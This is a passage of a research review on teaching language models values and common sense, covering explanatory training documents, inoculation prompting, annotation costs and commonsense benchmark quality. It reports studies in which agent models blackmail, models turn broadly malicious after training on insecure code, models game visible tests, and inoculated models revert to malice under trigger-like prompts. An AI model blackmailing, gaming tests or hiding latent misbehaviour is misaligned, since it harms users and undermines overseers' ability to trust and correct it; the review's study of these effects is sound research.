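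It's less clear that the reasons were responsible. The instructions for the deliberative answers also promoted particular values, such as leaving final decisions to people, so the explanations weren't the only difference. The advice set depended heavily on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The first drafts were already thoughtful advice written under similar instructions, so careful editing for content seems to have mattered at least as much as explaining.

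Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories describe a character's decisions and reasons from the character's point of view, and most have nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models started from a different point, so the figures can't be compared with those in the table. The stories resemble a small part of the model-raising proposal, which would present the whole corpus from this kind of perspective.

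Methods other than explanation may also have such broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for helpful and honest conduct in realistic scenarios, and reported improvements on dozens of tests outside the areas used for training.

Training on stories about well-behaved AIs does not always work either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories in which an AI chooses well, including why it avoided the alternative. A second model was trained on stories in which AIs choose badly. Both then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The two models still differed on questions like those in the stories, but when tested as agents, neither differed significantly from a model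 trained without the stories. On several conversational tests, training on the stories about bad AIs even improved results.

Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefit of its documents survived further training. The results may differ because OpenAI's documents described choices without teaching a spec. They may also differ because Anthropic's further training rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and had no safety component. An ordinary assistant gets both kinds of training, so neither experiment settles how long the effect of an explanation lasts.

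### Whether a model only learns to recite the reasons

A model trained on thousands of documents about a principle can talk about the principle but may not have learned to act on it.

Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem and found some reassuring evidence. Among their experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also answered open questions more in its spirit and blackmailed less often. However, these models had read different amounts and kinds of text, and more or better documents could have improved both memory and conduct without one leading to the other. The researchers also noticed that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did so.

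The charter experiment provides stronger evidence for the worry. One model followed the charter in 90% of the test cases, while another, trained on the 164 contrary examples, followed it in 13%. The two were nearly impossible to tell apart in conversation. Both could describe the clauses, and they said at about the same rate that they preferred following rules to making money.

In a related test, Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model by rewarding correct assignments, and let it write out its reasoning first. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could have seen only in the documents, but then picked the cheapest crew.

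A model that recites a principle without acting on it fails in much the same way as one that can explain that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, yet recommends walking there. This failure isn't inevitable, given how much the email-agent results improved. But what a model says about a principle is almost useless for finding out whether the principle guides its decisions.

### Explaining flawed examples

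Some training examples teach a model something useful along with something unwanted, and developers can't easily separate the two. In October 2025, two groups proposed inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training and leaves it out when people use the model. Like the preference tags used in pretraining, the instruction identifies what kind of example the model is being trained on.

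Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

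Another experiment used examples of insecure computer code. Training on these can make a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented this effect, although the model still wrote insecure code. A control sentence of similar form that didn't describe the fault did not prevent it, so the meaning of the added context mattered.

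The proposed explanation is that training pushes a model less towards tokens it already gives a high probability. For each token, the push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after an English question, so 1 − p is 0.99. If "You always speak in Spanish" raises the probability to 0.95, 1 − p falls to 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but it still has to learn the capitals.

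Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found support for this. In four out of five cases, sentences that provoked an unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to be better inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, the behaviour was writing code that passes only the visible test. None of their sentences provoked it, yet some still reduced it, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

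One of their experiments resembles the car-wash problem. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on a set in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. The model learned this shortcut and did badly on reviews where the pattern was reversed. When they added an instruction to the training prompt to score reviews higher if they mention ambience, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. "Nearby means walk" is the same type of shortcut. A developer could mark passages about short walks with a sentence such as "This person has nothing to bring", which might make the model less likely to recommend walking when someone does have something to bring. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

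Small changes to a prompt's wording can make a large difference. In a test about flattering users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Prompts usually work better if they provoke the unwanted behaviour, but such prompts can be hard to find. The ones tested in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to provoke bad advice or wider malice, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests before training.

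A more serious criticism is that the unwanted behaviour may remain and reappear in response to certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that inoculated models passed the standard tests but became malicious again when a prompt resembled the training sentence. Harmless prompts of a similar form could also trigger the behaviour, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples with written-out reasoning, made this rarer but did not eliminate it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and Warncke that wanted behaviour can also become dependent on the prompt.

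O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined inoculation with explanatory documents in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a word for a special mode and trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents explaining that AIs misbehave in this mode for research purposes and behave normally outside it. Then they fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with a prompt saying it was in this mode. Without the prompt, the model gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents, so the explanation gave the word its effect. But the method didn't work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, similar prompts could still bring the behaviour back, and an ordinary inoculation sentence worked better.

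### From values to everyday errands

These experiments are good evidence that stated reasons can steer what a model learns from examples. But they measured preferences, honesty, harmful actions and obedience to invented rules, not everyday knowledge, so they don't show whether stated reasons also improve common sense.

The step from values to common sense could be easier than it sounds. A model has no prior reason to connect cream cheese with American values, but large models already have the facts about cars. An explanation such as "people make trips to get things done, so check that the plan achieves the purpose" would only have to make them use those facts. But the main difficulty with the car-wash question is noticing that the car matters. The email agents faced an obvious dilemma, and nobody has shown that reading about a principle helps a model recognise an ordinary situation in which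 it applies.

The published scores are also incomplete, because they count only harmful actions. An agent that did nothing would score a perfect zero, though common sense also requires getting the task done. Documents that explain why to check for hidden requirements could likewise lead a model to apply those requirements too broadly. The documents would therefore also have to explain when a requirement stops mattering, and the fine-tuning would need to include some errands where that happens.

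## Deciding how much to annotate, checking quality and counting the cost

A developer can explain a principle once and use the explanation for thousands of examples, but the unstated background to ordinary text is different for every document, so the cost of adding it grows with the corpus.

### A budget for one trillion tokens

A corpus of one trillion tokens, split into documents of 1,000 tokens each, contains a billion documents. If people spend two minutes annotating each document and earn $15 an hour, each document costs 50 cents, so annotating the whole corpus costs $500 million and annotating 1% of it costs $5 million. If a model instead reads the whole corpus at $0.10 per million tokens and writes half as many tokens of annotation at $0.40 per million, the reading costs $100,000 and the writing $200,000.

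Actual rates in 2026 aren't far from these round figures. The average US data annotator earned $21 an hour in May, according to *Data Annotator Salary in the United States*, and the recruiting company Pin cites a survey that puts generalists at $15 to $25. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, with a 50% discount for batch jobs. From December, Google Cloud charges $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model. With these rates, the budget looks like this:

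| Who adds the background | Share of documents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, two minutes each | 100% | $700 million |
| People, two minutes each | 1% | $7 million |
| People, six minutes each | 1% | $21 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | $14 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | $350,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, batch price | 100% | $175,000 |

Six minutes per document is a more realistic estimate than two. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words, which take most people about three minutes to read. In two minutes, an annotator could skim a document and tick a topic, but not explain what its writer left out. Even at two minutes each, annotating every document would take about 17,000 person-years, more than eight times the labour that went into Cyc.

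The table leaves out some costs. Google Cloud bills a model's reasoning as output, so if Gemini 4 Argon reasons for 2,000 tokens before each 500-token passage, the bill rises from $14 million to $54 million. Training on the longer corpus takes about 50% more computing power. Hiring people also costs more than their wages, although some companies save money by hiring where pay is low. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites a 2025 investigation in which people who labelled data for Scale AI in the Philippines reported earning less than the legal minimum wage.

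Using GPT-6 Luna is 2,000 times cheaper than paying people to spend two minutes on each document, but a developer who relies on it loses a source of knowledge that isn't in existing text. Someone who has washed a car can mention things that hardly anyone writes down, whereas a model learned most of its facts from text that leaves those things out. This matters most for rare or local facts. The annotations in every document will also share one model's mistakes and habits.

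As a compromise, a model can draft the background and people can correct it, but this may not save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara) reports an experiment with 350 annotators in which suggestions from a model made people more confident but no faster. The annotators were labelling subjective material, so the result may not hold for plain facts. Still, people who become more confident without spending more time may be worse at catching a model's errors.

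### Choosing which documents to annotate

A developer who can afford to annotate only 1% of the documents could pick them at random. A random sample includes subjects that nobody thought to look for, and the developer can use it to estimate how often documents leave out background. But annotators will spend much of their time on price lists and match reports, which have little to do with everyday decisions.

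Choosing documents by topic avoids this. Diaries, advice columns and repair guides are full of errands and practical problems, and having GPT-6 Luna read the whole corpus to find them would cost about $100,000. But the choice of topics will reflect the developer's idea of everyday life.

The developer could also start from the model's failures. In the 500-prompt test of hidden constraints, models missed 38.5% of the presence constraints but only 7% to 18% of the other families. If all families come up equally often, a text about presence could prevent two to six times as many mistakes as a text about one of the others. In practice they won't come up equally often, so a better guide is

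benefit per dollar = f · e · r / c,

where f is how often users' questions involve the problem, e is how often the model gets it wrong, r is the share of those errors that annotation would fix, and c is the cost. A mistake that the model makes 5% of the time on a daily question may deserve more money than one it makes 40% of the time on a question that hardly anybody asks. The unknown is r, which only a training experiment can supply.

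Some types of failure should not be used to select documents for annotation, so that they can be used for testing. Part of the budget should go to random documents, which can reveal failures that no test covers.

No published study seems to have plotted commonsense scores against the share of pretraining documents with added background. The nearest evidence is on web addresses and explanations. Labelling 80% of documents with their web addresses worked as well as labelling 90%. T5 did worse on its own after training with explanations for every question than after training with explanations for 5% of them.

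More annotation is therefore not reliably better, so it makes sense to buy it in steps. Annotating 0.1% of the corpus would cost $2.1 million at six minutes a document. The developer could train small models on a tenth, half and all of those documents, and pay for more annotation only if the scores were still rising.

### Error rates in commonsense tests

A developer who selects documents based on a model's test failures also has to trust the tests. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) examined all 10,042 questions in the public validation set of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a short story. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in the questions and compared its judgments with people's on a subsample. Gemini agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

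| Fault | Share of HellaSwag questions |
|---|---|
| Another ending fits better than the official answer | 1.1% |
| More than one ending fits | 8.0% |
| The official answer contains spelling or grammar mistakes | 24.1% |
| The story contains spelling or grammar mistakes | 30.9% |
| At least one wrong ending is absurd in itself | 85.1% |

The error rate therefore ranges from 1% to 85%, depending on what counts as an error. At most one question in 11 has a doubtful label, although the 1.1% figure may be too low because Gemini knew the official answer when it judged the endings. The absurd endings are a separate problem because a model can reject them without reading the story. One recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". When Chizhov and colleagues removed the story, the ten models they tested kept 68% of their choices on average, and all ten got the same 18% of questions right.

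Newer tests have the problem too. *Global PIQA* (2025) is a commonsense test that more than 350 researchers wrote by hand in over 100 languages. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% on the 100 English questions and 79.7% when Chizhov and colleagues hid the questions and showed only the possible answers. The model may still be using common sense, because rejecting an answer such as "dry the phone in a hot oven" takes some even if nobody has asked about a phone. But a question that a model can answer without seeing it can't show whether the model connects a fact to a situation.

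Labels can also be wrong in that most people disagree with them. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer 30 questions from each of nine tests. Their answers matched the official labels 69.7% of the time on average, and 68% on Social IQa. For example, the official label for the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

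Ying and colleagues deliberately chose tests of subjective matters such as irony and morality, and people answered by moving sliders instead of picking an option, so the results don't show that 30% of the labels are wrong. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) distinguishes mislabelled examples from those with several reasonable readings, on which annotators can legitimately disagree. It cites a finding that 20% of the examples in several datasets about whether one sentence implies another are significantly ambiguous. Mislabelled examples need new labels, but ambiguous ones are worth keeping with both answers and the assumption behind each, such as where the annotator imagined the car.

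### Measuring agreement between annotators

Some disagreement comes from annotators' habits. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" are plausible. Some people say yes more readily than others. Kejriwal and colleagues call this variation level noise and measure it as the standard deviation of the annotators' average answers. If three annotators call 50%, 60% and 70% of the same sentences plausible, the level noise is about 8 percentage points.

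Annotators also differ over particular sentences, which produces pattern noise. Kejriwal and colleagues propose measuring this by how much the spread of answers varies from sentence to sentence. This measure is flawed because if annotators split evenly on every sentence, the spread is always the same and the result is zero, despite complete disagreement. The average spread per sentence would be a safer measure.

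Noise in the labels shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. Much of this error cancels out in a before-and-after comparison, which uses the same labels both times. But the error in a single score can be larger than the improvement shown for most kinds of added context.

Raw agreement between two annotators can be misleading as well. Suppose 5% of documents contain a hidden requirement, and two annotators each mark 5% of the documents at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the documents without having read any of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

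κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. *Peerify* (2026), a test of whether models can verify claims in peer reviews, compares automatic labels with the consensus of human annotators on 300 claims. The labels matched for 271 claims, or 90.3%. Because there were four possible labels, chance agreement was only about 28%, so kappa was 0.87. For the rare hidden requirement, the same 90.3% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero, because chance agreement would be slightly above 90.3%.

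### Mistakes and sameness in model-written background

People's mistakes partly cancel out if they are independent. When five people each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Asking one model five times doesn't help if the model has learned something false, such as that the Earth's rotation makes bathwater swirl. The model may repeat the claim wherever the subject comes up, and a student model will then be trained on thousands of documents that contain it, with little to contradict it.

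None of the experiments with written-out background seems to have counted how many of the writer's errors the student repeats. A developer could easily test this by collecting false statements from a sample of the background, then questioning two students about them, one trained on the background and the other on the plain text. The difference in how often they accept the statements would show how much misinformation the background passed on.

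Sameness is harder to notice, because each passage may look fine when read alone. The experience of the *Global PIQA* contributors suggests that models tend to write generic versions of everyday life. Of 146 groups, 16 started from questions drafted by a model, and the two that tracked how many they accepted kept only 14.6% and 22.0% of the drafts. A group writing in Tamil called the drafts "consistently inadequate". At the lower rate, if reading a draft takes a minute, people spend about seven minutes reading for each draft they keep. Background is easier to write than good test questions, so a larger share of background drafts may be usable.

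Paying people doesn't guarantee that they will write their own answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written with AI. The share who received such answers is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers noticed them more often (60%) and AI-written answers are hard to detect. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI for parts of the survey.

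Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use language models when they produce text. If a third of the annotators paid from the $7 million budget did so, the developer would spend about $2.3 million on text that GPT-6 Luna could have written for about $1,200. The developer would also believe that people wrote the text, which is worse than the wasted money.

Signs that a worker used AI include a generic style, answers very similar to other workers' and unusually fast completion, though none of these is proof. The crowdsourcing company Prolific reports in *LLM use in research* that around 30% of workers used AI on a task designed to make it tempting, and that simple measures cut this by almost half. Spoken explanations might work better than written ones for common sense, since people speak less formally and have less reason to paste. Velutharambath and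 colleagues also found that 13.6% of the researchers who noticed AI-written answers had kept some in their data without marking them. Developers who keep such answers should at least label them.

### A procedure for checking the background

Checking costs far less than writing, so it is a good use of human time even when a model writes everything. One possible procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample from each topic and each type of source.
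2. Ask two people to read each text without its background and list what the writer took for granted.
3. Show them the background and ask whether each statement is true, whether the text already says it, and whether it would hold for most readers. Hide any automatic score.
4. Mix in some passages with deliberate mistakes to see how many the checkers catch.
5. Sort the problems into false statements, omissions, ambiguous texts and technical faults.
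6. Correct the instructions, generate the background again and check a new sample.

The second step catches omissions, which people tend to overlook after reading a fluent explanation. The deliberate mistakes can be used to correct the error rate. If checkers find 24 of 30 planted mistakes, they miss a fifth, so an observed error rate of 10% suggests a true rate of about 12.5%.

Sorting the problems matters because a disagreement may have nothing to do with the content. *MIRROR* (2026), a test of whether models know their own limits, describes an audit in which one person judged 420 items with the automatic labels hidden and disagreed with 42 of them. In one group of 220 items, all 35 disagreements were parsing errors, which rewriting the items would not have fixed.

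Checking a sample of 300 documents costs $1,260 if two checkers each spend six minutes on every document. If 30 contain an error, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 14%, which is precise enough to reject a bad batch. But a sample of 300 is too small to show that the background is nearly perfect. Even if the checkers find no errors, the true rate could be as high as 1%, or 10 million documents in a corpus of a billion.

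The procedure also misses mistakes that the checkers share. Many people believe the bathtub story, so claims about physics need checkers who know physics. Repeated checks find faults even in careful work. Native speakers wrote or checked every *Global PIQA* question, yet they changed 7.3% of them in the original language during the last round.

### How much common sense people share

Checkers can confirm that a statement is true and still disagree about whether it is obvious. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts tried to measure this in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). Each participant rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most people would, according to *Commonsensicality*, by the researchers' laboratory, CSSLab. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting later used the same statements and participants in a comparison with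 language models.

If a share p of people agree with a statement, its consensus is c = 2|p − ½|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Its awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. The overall score is √(c · a), so a statement scores highly only if people agree on it and know that they agree. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country" and 21 expected most others to agree. This gives c = 0.73, a = 0.95 and a score of 0.83.

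Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Shared sets of beliefs were much rarer. According to Liu's (2024) slides, titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, only about 8% of people gave the same answers on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody did on half of them. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The calculation used 50 claims, ranging from widely accepted to disputed, and a statistical model predicted most of the answers because nobody could rate all 4,407 statements. Liu notes that these shortcuts probably overstated agreement. But the measure is also very strict, because small disagreements multiply. If 81% of people accept each of 12 claims and their doubts are unrelated, only about 8% (0.81¹²) accept all 12. For training data, agreement on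 single statements matters more, since a model can use one fact without the others.

Language models reproduce this pattern of agreement only roughly. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same two questions to 35 models and scored each as if it were another participant. Twenty-five scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Most of these models are now old, but the scores weren't significantly related to how much users liked a model in general, so newer and more popular models may not do better.

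Nguyen and colleagues also treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agrees. The resulting scores for each statement correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at best, while two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The real gap is probably wider, because each half has only about 12 ratings per statement and is noisier than the full sample used to test the models. A model that writes background for a corpus therefore cannot reliably predict which facts people share.

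All the participants were English-speaking US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so these figures say nothing about other countries.

### Everyday knowledge in other languages

*Global PIQA* covers 141 language varieties in two parts. For one part, contributors wrote new questions in their own language, and the final selection has 100 for each of 136 varieties. About 60% of these involve local food, customs or similar knowledge. The other part has 103 questions about topics such as the properties of objects, translated into 131 varieties.

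Some leading closed models average over 90% on both parts, but averages hide large differences between languages. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, no model scored above 33%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Low scores can mean that a model barely understands the language or that it doesn't know the local way of life. Comparing the two parts helps to separate these problems:

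| Language | Best score, translated questions | Best score, local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |

The translated questions have four options and the local ones two, so guessing gives 25% on the translated part and 50% on the local part. That makes the drops for Lingala and Malagasy more striking. The models can evidently read these languages but lack knowledge that their speakers take for granted, which added context is supposed to supply. For Ekpeye, background facts would probably help little until the model has been trained on more Ekpeye text. The local questions vary in difficulty between languages, so the comparison is only rough.

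Translation also showed that some supposedly universal knowledge is local. The researchers dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The Urhobo translator had to borrow the words for blue and yellow. A developer who translates English background into other languages will have the same problem, and can't use *Global PIQA* to avoid it because the dataset's licence forbids training on the questions or on material generated from them.

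### Saying for whom a fact holds

Annotations can state the limits of the context they provide. For example, an annotator can specify that the school year starts in September in the United States, rather than implying that it does everywhere. For disputed statements, the annotation could include how many raters agreed, such as 19 of 22 US raters. A model trained on such annotations could learn that people differ, and about what.

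This works best when the difference follows something a label can name and a user is likely to reveal, such as their country. Even then the effect may be modest, as it was on the paired country questions in the MAPLE experiments. Other differences don't match such categories. Within the US sample, CSSLab reports little variation between demographic groups, so a label for age or political leaning might explain very little.

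Labels about a group also depend on which of its members provide them. *Global PIQA* warns that its questions are snapshots from particular contributors, may contain stereotypes and don't necessarily represent whole cultures. A label such as "in Madagascar" can turn one contributor's habits into a claim about 30 million people. Asking more people in each place would help, but every extra label adds to the cost. At six minutes per label and $21 an hour, collecting 20 people's views on each of 1,000 statements costs $42,000 for one group and $5.7 million for 136 groups.

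Unnecessary labels can also do harm. A car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, whatever the country. If the training text says that this is true in Britain, a model might learn that it may not be true in France.
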